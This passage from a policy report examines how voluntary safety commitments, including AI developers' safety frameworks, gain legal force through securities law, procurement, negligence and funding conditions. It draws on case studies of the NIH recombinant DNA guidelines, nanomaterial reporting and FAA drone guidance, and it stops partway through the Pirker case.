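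### Securities law

Investors who sue for securities fraud must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and that they relied on it when trading and lost money as a result. Only people who bought or sold the company's securities can bring such a claim. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue, and does not have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

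Vague optimism does not count as a misstatement, and courts have treated codes of conduct the same way. Hewlett-Packard shareholders sued, alleging a loss of $10 billion, after chief executive Mark Hurd resigned in 2010 over breaches of the company's standards. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational", according to Shearman & Sterling's *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Securities Class Action*. A code expresses a view about how people should behave and does not imply that they always do. The judges worried that a contrary ruling could turn any corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

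Investors are more likely to succeed in suing over a company's factual claims than over its general statements. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that its accident rate was better than the industry average. After an explosion killed 29 miners at its Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, shareholders alleged that the safety figures were misleading. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed, and it settled for $265 million. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could safely tell investors that it puts safety first, but would take a real legal risk by falsely telling them that it had run a particular test on a particular model.

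Securities law protects investors' money, so if a company breaks a safety promise and its share price does not move when the news comes out, its shareholders have no loss to claim for. A developer whose shares do not trade publicly also has far fewer investors who could sue.

### Government contracts

A federal agency can write a voluntary standard into its purchase contracts. A supplier that accepts those terms is then contractually bound to do what it had only promised the public, and the agency can end the contract over a breach. A supplier that lies about its compliance may also violate the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money if the falsehood is material to payment. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

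Brian Markus, who had worked on cybersecurity at the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that the company had misrepresented how far it met the cybersecurity requirements in its contracts with the Pentagon and NASA. The company settled for $9 million in 2022, and Markus received $2.61 million of that. If a company breaks an AI safety commitment, an employee in a similar position may well be the most likely person to find out.

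A government buyer can give bidders credit for joining a voluntary scheme and later make joining a condition of the award, as Tillipman (2026) explains in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*. FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, started as guidance from the White House budget office. It became a practical necessity for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. Tillipman expects something similar from an executive order of June 2026, which invites developers to give the government access to frontier models before release and expressly rules out a licensing system. Federal requirements can also reach a developer that has never dealt with the government, because a contractor that builds a product on the developer's model will want the developer to accept the same duties.

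The government's contract terms, however, depend on its own priorities. One clause that Tillipman describes, which the Department of Energy introduced in 2026 for subcontractors at every tier, concerns "unbiased AI", not dangerous capabilities. An agency can also overlook a breach. If it keeps paying a supplier that it knows is falling short, the False Claims Act becomes much harder to use, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that such payments are strong evidence that the requirement was not material. The terms are spread across thousands of contracts, so outsiders may never learn that an agency has overlooked a breach.

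### Negligence

Negligence law lets people sue a company that has injured them, whether or not they were its customers. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. A promise or an industry code mainly helps with the second point, as evidence of what reasonable care required.

The leading American case on industry practice is named after a tug, the *T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 it and another tug were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed weather forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Most of the industry did not supply radios either, but Judge Learned Hand ruled against the tugs' owners in 1932. He wrote that courts, rather than industries, decide what is reasonable, because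 there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

In a negligence case, industry standards are evidence but are not conclusive. An AI developer that followed a weak industry code could still lose, and ignoring a strong one would give the other side useful evidence. Most American courts treat a company's internal rules in much the same way. Breaking them does not prove negligence, because a company may hold itself to a stricter standard than the law does. Virginia's courts generally keep such rules from juries. One argument for excluding them is that companies would otherwise avoid writing demanding rules, and an AI company's lawyers might likewise advise against a demanding safety framework.

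Duty is often the greater obstacle to a negligence claim. The factory workers who sued Wal-Mart also claimed negligence, and they lost because the court found that Wal-Mart had no duty to protect them from their own employers. A developer whose model helped a stranger commit a crime would probably make a similar argument. A negligence claim also requires that someone has been hurt, so a company could skip its promised tests for years without giving anyone a claim. After a catastrophe, the damages might exceed everything the company owns.

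### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework gained force through purchasing and through negligence law, without becoming a general legal duty. President Obama ordered its creation in 2013, a year after a cybersecurity bill failed in the Senate. NIST wrote it for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, and sorted security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each function, it listed results to aim for, such as knowing which devices are connected to a network, and pointed to existing technical standards for achieving them. The framework has no pass mark. An organization using it describes its current security and the security it wants, then plans how to close the gap.

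Federal agencies adopted the framework through their annual security audits, and Liu attributes the smooth change to existing arrangements. Every agency already had a chief information officer in charge of security and an inspector general who audited it, so the new audit questions of 2016 required no extra staff or money. Agencies were using the framework's vocabulary before President Trump first required it in Executive Order 13800 of May 2017. The order also held agency heads personally responsible for managing cybersecurity risk. The budget office could enforce the order, but members of the public could not.

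The framework probably spread from agencies to their contractors, and then to other firms, as much through custom as through legal obligation. The main cybersecurity clause in defence contracts, for example, refers to a separate, more detailed NIST standard for protecting sensitive information.

Ohio used the framework differently, as part of a legal defence. Under a 2018 statute, a business sued over a data breach has a complete defence to negligence and similar claims if it proves that it had a written security programme, complied with it, and reasonably conformed to the NIST framework or another listed standard. The defence does not cover claims for breach of contract. The legislature stated that it was not setting a minimum standard, so a business that ignores the framework breaks no Ohio law but gives up the defence. Liu also lists Iowa and Connecticut among the states with such laws.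 For businesses that qualify, these statutes partly reverse the *T.J. Hooper* rule, because following the standard can end the case even if a jury would have thought the precautions inadequate.

Liu thinks the framework became as binding as it did because the government was applying it to its own agencies and suppliers, though it stayed voluntary for most private firms. In Liu's view, the government had no such leverage over the firms that the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights was meant to cover. Liu thinks federal spending on AI could work in the same way as the framework. But while an agency can audit its own passwords and networks, Tillipman doubts that most agency buyers could assess a frontier model's dangerous capabilities. They would have to rely on a central testing body, and could require in their contracts only what that body could check.

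### Promises that are hard to break

Each of these legal routes works better against a precise promise. If a developer says it "aims to" test its models for dangerous capabilities, it breaks that promise only if it never really tried, which an outsider could hardly prove without seeing its internal documents. If the developer instead says it will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it, the release date and the test report would show whether it kept its promise.

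The 2023 White House pledges did not include criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. One pledge, for example, was to "empower" trust and safety teams. To score companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to turn the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own. The 2026 accord also mixes specific promises with vague ones. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies agreed to hire an independent auditor and to set up a board committee to read its reports, and anyone with access to the company could check both. They also agreed to "robust internal controls", which is too vague to check in the same way.

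According to Kelley Drye's commentary, the FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it makes on an ordinary consumer rather than by how a contracts lawyer would parse it. The FTC could therefore win against a company that hid an escape clause in small print, but it would have a weaker case against one that was openly vague.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Deception law limits this to some extent. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, for loosening its privacy policy and applying the new version to data it had collected under the old one. But a safety framework mostly governs models that do not exist yet. A developer that rewrites its framework before the next release has not obviously deceived anyone, because it has told the public what it will now do. Laws that require developers to follow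 their own frameworks have a similar gap if a developer can revise its framework at any time.

A central criticism of frontier AI commitments in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is that developers revise them unilaterally, do not have to justify their decisions in any forum, and have a reason to weaken their standards when a rival does.

When a company weakens a published commitment, journalists, employees and legislators can compare the two versions, and the company has to explain in public why it now promises less. Without a published policy, it could have made the same change without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to prefer a framework that its author can amend to none at all. But how much an amendment hurts the company depends on who is watching and whether they can go elsewhere. A developer that loosens its rules alone may lose staff and customers to a more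 careful rival, but it may lose very little if its rivals loosen theirs in the same month.

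## Recombinant DNA guidelines enforced through research funding

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked scientists around the world to stop doing certain recombinant DNA experiments. Like a company's safety pledge, the request was not legally binding. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made stricter rules a condition of its grants. Congress considered extending those rules to everyone but never did, and they are still a condition of NIH grants.

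### From a pause to the NIH guidelines

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting segments from the DNA of two organisms and joining them. They can then put the joined DNA into a living cell, often the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies it as it multiplies. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and by 1973 some biologists doing this work feared that a harmless strain might pick up a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance and then escape by infecting a laboratory worker.

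In July 1974, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published a letter in *Science* in which it asked colleagues to put off the most worrying experiments, asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The 150 people there included 52 foreign scientists, 16 members of the press and 4 lawyers, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). They agreed that a few experiments should wait and that the rest could go ahead behind suitable barriers. They adopted the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible (*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*).

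NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met immediately after the Asilomar conference and proposed using the conference's recommendations until it could write more detailed guidelines, which took more than a year. Most of the critics who wrote in about the committee's July 1975 draft thought it was too lax, and in December the committee voted item by item to choose among three competing versions. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976.

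The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. At P1, scientists worked on open benches in a room that the public could enter. P3 required controlled access, inward airflow and enclosed safety cabinets. P4 required a sealed facility with airlocks, showers and treated exhaust air, like those used for the most dangerous known germs. For riskier work, scientists also had to use "biological containment", which meant working with bacteria or viruses that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

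To choose a containment level, a scientist considered where the DNA came from, how pure it was, and what the host and the carrier molecule could do if they escaped. The guidelines ranked primate DNA as more dangerous than DNA from simpler organisms because it is closer to human DNA. They banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment and most work with DNA from dangerous microbes. Each institution had to set up a biohazard committee, which reviewed projects and could demand stricter precautions than NIH did.

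NIH admitted that nobody had ever produced a hazardous organism with recombinant DNA, and that its confidence in the guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists". It generally chose stricter rules than the scientists at Asilomar had recommended. For example, the Asilomar recommendations called for only minimal containment for an experiment with part of a monkey virus, while the guidelines required P3 or P4 containment.

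### Why universities had to comply and companies did not

Universities accepted the guidelines as a condition of NIH funding, and NIH warned that it would end the funding of grantees and contractors who did not comply. The guidelines were not a regulation, and NIH could not fine anyone for breaking them. Fredrickson also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment procedures, a sanction much like the one Marchant describes for stem cell research.

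According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson preferred guidelines to regulation because scientists would accept them more readily and NIH could revise them more easily as it learned. NIH also considered leaving the Asilomar recommendations in place, but rejected the idea because it expected voluntary compliance to erode if nobody faced a penalty.

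In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorization to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, with recombinant DNA. An investigation found that he had broken both the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines and federal rules on human subjects. The resulting NIH penalty hurt his existing grants and, for three years, his chances of getting new ones.

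Other federal agencies that funded such research also adopted the guidelines, but funding conditions could not bind companies that took no federal money. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reports that most companies had decided to comply voluntarily. According to the National Library of Medicine's history, however, the FDA and other agencies compelled private laboratories to follow the guidelines. Johnson's account is more convincing, since senators were still trying in 1980 to require private firms even to notify the government of their work.

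NIH's advisory committee wrote safety standards for large-scale production and reviewed proposals that companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted voluntarily. It sometimes considered whether to meet in private to protect trade secrets. Fredrickson encouraged the committee to fill this role until the FDA and other agencies could build up their own expertise. Companies that hoped to sell a drug such as insulin would eventually need FDA approval, which probably made volunteering more attractive.

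### Cambridge makes the guidelines law

Local politicians acted faster than Congress. Harvard was planning a special facility for recombinant DNA work, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its first hearing on the subject the day NIH released the guidelines. Two weeks later the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on certain kinds of experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). It later extended the moratorium by three months.

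Meanwhile a review board made up mainly of residents without scientific training recommended that the research continue under stricter conditions than NIH's. The council put the board's proposals into an ordinance on 7 February 1977 (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). Laboratories had to write a safety manual and train all their staff, and a city biohazards committee would oversee them. The ordinance made the guidelines binding on all such research in the city, whoever paid for it.

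A further ordinance in 1981 dealt mainly with commercial manufacturing. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* named Biogen, which planned to open in East Cambridge, among the affected firms. Its officials had said they would be happy to follow the NIH guidelines. The ordinance did not keep the industry away, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

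### Why Congress passed nothing

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979. Senator Edward Kennedy, who complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy "in private", sponsored the best-known one. His bill and a House bill, H.R. 11192, both passed full committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

The failure is odd because the main parties agreed on the substance. Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a staff paper for a House subcommittee, recalls that the relevant subcommittees, the White House, NIH and most scientists all wanted the NIH guidelines to apply to everyone. The 1977 bills stalled over administrative detail, and many amendments slowed them further. The 1978 House bill was meant to avoid this by being short and temporary. For two years, it would have applied the containment rules to all public and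 private laboratories, let the government inspect them, and set a civil fine of $5,000, which Zimmerman considered essential for private industry. Fredrickson personally endorsed the bill.

The remaining dispute was over federal pre-emption of local rules. Under the bill, a city could keep its own rules only if they were stricter than the federal ones and necessary to protect health or the environment. Universities lobbied for stronger pre-emption, and environmental groups lobbied against it.

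Scientists were also becoming less afraid of the research, as new findings convinced them that it could be done safely. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, described an intensive campaign against the toughest provisions by scientists, some of whom had helped to raise the alarm. Kennedy backed away in the autumn of 1977. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* attributes the failure of the bills partly to the success of the guidelines. This is plausible, since a working grant condition left legislators with less reason to settle their differences.

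The government could have acted without Congress, because section 361 of the Public Health Service Act let the health secretary make regulations to control communicable disease. Officials reviewed this option at length and concluded, Zimmerman says, that it would work legally. They rejected it because they thought it might set a precedent for regulating other activities.

### Relaxing the rules

The 1976 guidelines had no procedure for amending them, and NIH did not add one until it revised them in December 1978. From then on, NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before the advisory committee debated it in public, and the director made the final decision. NIH also added 14 members to the committee, including six who were not biologists.

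In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines.

That same year two committee members, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, proposed turning the remaining guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter calling for the pause. A working group disagreed with the proposal, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The guidelines were by then much less strict than in 1976.

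### Field trials and the Coordinated Framework

NIH also moved away from its ban on deliberate release. In 1983 it approved a plan by University of California scientists to spray crops with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. Environmental groups sued. In February 1985 the D.C. Circuit held that NIH had not adequately considered whether the test needed an environmental impact statement, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). NIH's guidelines were not a regulation, but its approval of an experiment was still a government decision that had to comply with environmental law.

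A company without NIH money did not need that approval, so the ruling did little to control commercial releases. The White House addressed that problem in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided products among agencies under existing statutes. The FDA would regulate genetically engineered drugs and foods, the EPA microbes used as pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture plants that might be pests. The framework's premise was that an agency should judge a product by its characteristics and use, and that the technique used to make it did not require a new law.

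Commercial products therefore came under binding rules although Congress had passed no recombinant DNA statute. Laboratory research stayed under the NIH guidelines.

### The guidelines in 2026

The guidelines now apply to every recombinant or synthetic DNA project at an organization that receives NIH support for such work, even if someone else pays for the project. In April 2024, NIH announced the latest substantive change, which added requirements for research on gene drives, which spread a genetic trait through a population faster than normal inheritance would (NIH, 2024). Since June 2025, the local committees, now called institutional biosafety committees, have had to post their meeting minutes online.

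In September 2025 NIH began work on a replacement for the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a policy covering all research with biohazards that could threaten human health, including unmodified germs. The draft would drop genetically modified plants from coverage and let committees delegate the review of some low-risk work. Public comment closed on 19 October 2026. The existing guidelines stay in force until a final policy takes effect, six months after it is published.

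Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), if NIH abolishes its guidelines, the version then in effect remains law in the city. If NIH amends them, the amendments take effect automatically unless the health commissioner acts within sixty days. The ordinance does not make clear which provision would apply if NIH replaced the guidelines completely, so Cambridge might end up enforcing guidelines that NIH had abandoned.

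### How well it worked

Many biologists are proud of this history. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call it "a remarkable success story" and point to the insulin, vaccines and crops that followed. They also think that the fears voiced at Asilomar were "greatly overstated". But if the organisms were never very dangerous, the absence of an accident is weak evidence that the containment rules would have stopped one. Better evidence of success is that scientists complied and NIH loosened the rules as it learned more.

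The caution also slowed research. In the preface to a memoir, Fredrickson wrote that the Asilomar rules restricted experiments so severely that they "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, estimates in the memoir's foreword that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. Walters still considers the caution prudent, because in 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the harm. That seems right, though NIH could have avoided some of the delay if the 1976 guidelines had included a way to amend them.

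The recombinant DNA guidelines were only partly self-governance. Scientists called the pause and wrote the first rules, but NIH funding kept the rules in force after some of those scientists wanted to make them voluntary. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH should not regulate research it funded. Scientists also faced pressure inside universities. Ursula Goodenough, a Harvard biologist, dropped out of the debate and said that she and others were "feeling very pressured", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977).

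The public had little say at Asilomar but gained more later through open meetings and the enlarged committee. Scientists had feared that outsiders would stop the research, but the residents on the Cambridge board let it continue after hearing the arguments.

NIH never required commercial laboratories without NIH funding to follow its guidelines. Enforcement through funding suited the 1970s because the federal government paid for most recombinant DNA research. By 1995, according to figures Walters cites, industry was spending $18.6 billion a year on health research and the federal government $13.4 billion. The 2026 draft would still only encourage organizations without NIH funding to follow the policy, and NIH has asked the public how to persuade them.

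## Voluntary reporting of nanomaterials and the rule that followed

NIH could withhold grants from a university that ignored its recombinant DNA guidelines. Regulators had no similar leverage over the companies selling nanomaterials in the 2000s, so Britain and the United States began by asking them to volunteer information, but few companies did. The EPA made reporting compulsory nine years after it launched its voluntary programme, and the rule has also produced few reports.

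### What regulators did not know

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and most definitions of nanomaterials cover structures between 1 and 100 nanometres. At that scale a substance can behave differently than it does in bulk. Gold can look red or purple, and other materials become stronger or react more readily. Companies make nanomaterials for these properties, which may also affect what a material does in a lung or a river. A gram of very small particles has far more surface than a gram of larger ones. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, experiments on mice and rats suggested that the surface area of inhaled titanium dioxide particles predicts their toxicity better than their weight does.

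American chemical law mostly did not distinguish chemicals by particle size. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the EPA before it makes a chemical that is not on the agency's inventory. The EPA identified chemicals by their molecular structure, so nanoscale titanium dioxide counted as the same chemical as the ordinary white pigment, and its makers did not have to notify the agency. Carbon nanotubes counted as new because their carbon atoms are arranged differently from those in graphite. Companies also had to report regularly on chemicals they made in quantities above 25,000 pounds, but a nanomaterial might never reach that threshold. GAO found that the EPA had registered at least one pesticide without knowing it contained nanomaterials.

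### Two voluntary programmes

Britain's environment department, Defra, acted first. It had very little evidence on the risks of engineered nanomaterials, which made it hard to tell whether existing regulations covered them (Defra, 2006). From September 2006 to September 2008, it invited companies and researchers to submit whatever data they had. Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme* quoted the minister, Lord Rooker, as saying it was "critical that as many companies and organizations as possible get involved".

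Defra's Voluntary Reporting Scheme had received six submissions by April 2007 and nine by that July. The count was still nine in May 2008, when Defra recommended stating the scheme's objectives and data requirements more clearly (Technology Law Source, 2008). Defra also paid for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies involved (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The scheme received 11 submissions in total, nine from industry and two from universities.

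The EPA spent two and a half years on meetings and consultations before it launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program on 28 January 2008. Under its Basic Program, companies would send in existing information about their materials, ideally within six months. Under the In-Depth Program, they would work with the agency on a plan to produce new test data. The EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations to encourage them to join.

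EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) gives the results for the first year. By the six-month deadline, 16 companies and trade associations had reported 91 materials, and by December 2008, 29 had reported 123. Four companies had agreed to deeper testing. The programme ended in December 2009, and GAO put the final totals at 31 companies and 132 materials.

The EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. It compared the submissions with a commercial database of nanomaterials for sale and an inventory of consumer products advertised as containing them. Neither list was designed for this purpose. The first mixed research materials with commercial ones, and the second relied on unchecked advertising claims. But even if the lists had overstated the market fourfold, more than half of the materials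 would have gone unreported. The agency also counted the underlying chemicals, so that ten sizes of the same oxide would count once. It found 91 chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. Companies had voluntarily reported 28 of them, including 13 reported only as research materials.

The submissions also lacked the information that the EPA most needed. Most described a material, its uses and how companies managed its risks, but very few included studies of its toxicity or of what happened to it in the environment. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, complained that companies had kept much of the remaining information from the public (Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanomaterials Reporting Program Just Scratches Surface of Industry Use* (2009)). The EPA nevertheless called the programme successful so far, because in less than a year it had learned things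 it would not otherwise have known. That is a fair point, but the agency had set out to get a scientific basis for regulating, and it conceded that many of the gaps in the safety data remained.

### A safety framework written by a company

The Environmental Defense Fund, then called Environmental Defense, had already tried a different voluntary approach. In June 2007, it and the chemical company DuPont published the Nano Risk Framework, probably the closest thing in this field to a frontier safety framework. Under the framework, a company would describe a material and its intended use, profile its hazards and likely exposures from manufacture to disposal, evaluate the risks, choose ways to manage them, decide whether to proceed, document that decision, and review it as new information arrived. Where data were missing, the company was supposed to assume a reasonable worst case until it had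 better information.

DuPont tried the framework on a titanium dioxide additive for plastics, carbon nanotubes, and iron particles for cleaning polluted groundwater. It decided not to use the iron particles on its own sites until it knew more about what they turned into underground. The framework could therefore affect a decision, at least at the company that had helped write it.

DuPont also made the framework mandatory for its own nanomaterials. Other companies could adopt it but did not have to tell anyone if they did, so outsiders had no good way to measure its uptake. A coalition of unions and environmental groups had rejected the draft in April 2007, arguing that it was public relations and would delay proper regulation. Companies that skipped the framework faced no consequence, and the EPA still had to find out for itself what was on the market.

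### From orders to a reporting rule

The EPA used its existing binding powers over new chemicals while the voluntary programme was running. In 2008 it signed consent orders with a maker of carbon nanotubes, because the company's notices did not contain enough information to judge the health risk. The orders required the company to limit exposure and releases and to run certain tests.

A consent order binds only the company that signs it. To bind other companies, the EPA can issue a significant new use rule, which requires any company to notify the agency before using a chemical in a way that the rule lists as new. The agency then has 90 days to limit or prohibit that use. The EPA issued its first two of these rules for nanomaterials in 2008, and in November 2009 it proposed one that would extend the nanotube conditions to other manufacturers.

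The larger gap was in nanoscale versions of chemicals already on the inventory. GAO reported in 2010 that the EPA planned to propose three rules that December. The first would treat nanoscale versions as new uses, the second would require companies to report what they knew, and the third would require them to test 15 to 20 materials. The problem with the first rule was that many of the uses were no longer new. For the third, the law required the EPA to show that a chemical might be dangerous, or that companies made it in large quantities, before it could demand tests, but the agency wanted the tests largely because it did not know whether the materials were dangerous.

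EPA proposed the reporting rule in April 2015, more than four years late, and issued the final version in January 2017. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) calls the rule the first federal environmental regulation to require reporting specifically on nanomaterials.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | EPA holds its first public meeting on a voluntary programme | |
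| January 2008 | Voluntary programme starts | 2 years 7 months |
| December 2009 | Voluntary programme ends | 1 year 11 months |
| April 2015 | EPA proposes a compulsory reporting rule | 5 years 4 months |
| January 2017 | EPA issues the final rule | 1 year 9 months |
| August 2018 | First reports fall due | 1 year 7 months |

Under EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), companies had to report once on each form of a nanomaterial they had made or processed in the previous three years. They also have to report on new forms, normally 135 days before they start making them. A report covers the material's identity, production volume, uses, manufacturing methods and likely exposures, and any health and safety information the company has or can reasonably obtain.

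The rule does not require companies to test anything or to wait for the EPA's permission before starting production. It exempts companies with annual sales below $11 million, although GAO had warned that small start-ups were doing much of the development. It also exempts research quantities and does not apply to cosmetics, drugs, food or pesticides, which other laws cover. The EPA decided not to publish an inventory of nanomaterials based on the reports. Companies did not have to resubmit information they had already given the EPA under the voluntary programme.

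The EPA estimated that 2,681 companies would respond to the rule. Its *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, a 2024 request to renew the paperwork, shows that 37 had done so since 2017. The agency received 27 reports between September 2020 and August 2023.

### Did only firms with little to hide volunteer?

The low turnout for the voluntary programmes may suggest that companies with worrying data stayed away. Some evidence is consistent with this. By January 2009 the EPA had found nothing in the submissions that called for action to protect health or the environment. But few submissions contained any toxicity data, so the agency was unlikely to find many problems even if they existed.

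The companies that volunteered for deeper testing are harder to reconcile with the inference. All four made carbon nanotubes or another carbon nanoparticle, and the EPA was then restricting one manufacturer's nanotubes as a possible health risk, so these companies seemingly had more to worry about than most. They may have volunteered because nanotubes counted as new chemicals. Their makers, unlike companies selling nanoscale titanium dioxide, had to get through the EPA's review anyway and had reason to stay on good terms with it. Parrillo's interviews support this explanation, since firms that need something from an agency feel the most pressure to follow its advice.

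The 2017 rule provides another test of whether many companies stayed out of the voluntary programme to hide something. If they had, a legal requirement should have brought them in, but only 37 companies reported in about seven years under the rule, compared with 31 in two years under the voluntary programme. The comparison is imperfect because the rule exempted small companies and, in most cases, materials that the EPA had already reviewed as new chemicals since 2005. A company determined to hide its data might also have ignored the rule. Still, the numbers don't support the idea that many secretive companies would have reported if legally required to. They suggest that either the EPA's original estimate was far too high or many companies that should have reported did not.

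Confidentiality is a likely reason for staying out, since a company may want to keep its manufacturing process from competitors even if its product is safe. edie's *Defra seeks to clear up tiny problem*, a trade report on the British launch, hinted that firms that had spent heavily on research might hold back. In the American programme, two participants claimed that even their names were confidential (EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program*).

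Cost mattered too, at least for start-ups. The EPA later estimated that the compulsory form would require about 107 hours of work and $7,700 per report. That is a serious burden for a company with five employees, but it is unlikely to have deterred a large chemical manufacturer. Volunteers received little in return, and companies that stayed out faced no penalty.

Many companies also may not have known whether they had anything to report. More than a year after the launch, Defra was rewriting its guidance to explain the scheme's purpose. Even the binding rule left room for doubt. A material is reportable only if it has properties that depend on its size and those properties are "a reason" for making it that way. A change in particle size creates a separately reportable form only if it is deliberate, exceeds seven times the standard deviation of the measurements, and comes with a similarly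 large change in another property, such as surface area. Processors objected that they did not know the particle sizes in the mixtures they bought. The EPA postponed the rule's effective date from May to August 2017 to finish its guidance, and warned at the top of that guidance that it would not answer every question (EPA, 2017).

The most important explanation may be that companies had tested little and so had little safety information to share. The Basic Program, the British scheme and the 2017 rule all asked for information that companies already had, so a firm could cooperate fully while knowing almost nothing about the hazards of its product. Only the In-Depth Program asked for new data. Four companies joined it, and the EPA concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". The 2017 rule was compulsory but did nothing to change that, and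 under it a company that runs extra tests will have more to report about its next product.

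## Drone guidance enforced as law before there were drone regulations

When small drones appeared, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, already had a rule against careless flying and a statute that defined aircraft very broadly. But it had no regulation written for drones until the end of 2015. It relied instead on guidance, which began as advice to hobbyists and grew into a ban on commercial flights. In 2013 the agency fined a drone pilot $10,000, and the next year a judge ruled that there had been no enforceable rule for the pilot to break.

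### Advice for hobbyists, a ban for businesses

The FAA's *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (1981) was a one-page advisory circular, a type of guidance, that set voluntary standards for people who flew model aircraft. The agency asked them to choose sites away from schools, hospitals and other populated areas, and to test a new model before flying it near spectators. It also asked them to stay below 400 feet, tell an airport if they flew within three miles of it, and give way to full-sized aircraft.

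The circular lasted 34 years. The FAA cancelled it by mistake in October 2014 and reinstated it within days, according to AVweb's *RC Model Rules Reinstated*. The agency issued a replacement in September 2015.

By 2005 public bodies wanted to fly drones in the United States for work such as border patrol, and the FAA wrote interim guidance for its staff on approving the flights case by case. In February 2007 it published a broader policy notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*. Under the policy, nobody could fly a drone in national airspace "without specific authority". A government body could get a certificate for a particular operation, and the FAA had issued more than 50 of these in two years. Hobbyists could rely on the 1981 circular. A business needed an airworthiness certificate, as for any other aircraft, but the FAA was issuing only experimental certificates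 for civil drones. It had issued five, and their holders could not fly for payment.

The notice therefore amounted to a ban on commercial drone flights. A photographer could not charge for a flight that a hobbyist could make for fun. The FAA acknowledged that some businesses had been flying under the 1981 circular and told them it did not cover them. The agency invited feedback but had not taken public comments before announcing the policy, and courts may treat wording like the notice's as binding in practice.

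The ban's legality depended on whether existing regulations required commercial drones to have an airworthiness certificate. If they did, the notice only explained them, and the FAA did not need to take comments. If they did not, the FAA had created the ban itself and should have followed the full procedure for a legislative rule.

### Huerta v. Pirker

On 17 October 2011 Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, flew a Ritewing Zephyr over the University of Virginia. The Zephyr was an electric flying wing that weighed less than five pounds and sold for about $130. A communications firm was paying Pirker for aerial photographs and video of the campus and medical centre. In an account attached to the judge's decision in the NTSB's *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), the FAA alleged that Pirker flew the drone as low as ten feet, under a crane, through a tunnel with moving vehicles, and within about 100 feet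 of an active heliport. The FAA also alleged that he flew it straight at a person on a sidewalk, who had to dodge.

The FAA proposed a $10,000 penalty against Pirker in April 2012 and imposed it in June 2013. It charged him under section 91.13(a) of its regulations, which prohibits operating an aircraft so carelessly or recklessly that it endangers other people or their property. It did not charge him with flying commercially without approval.

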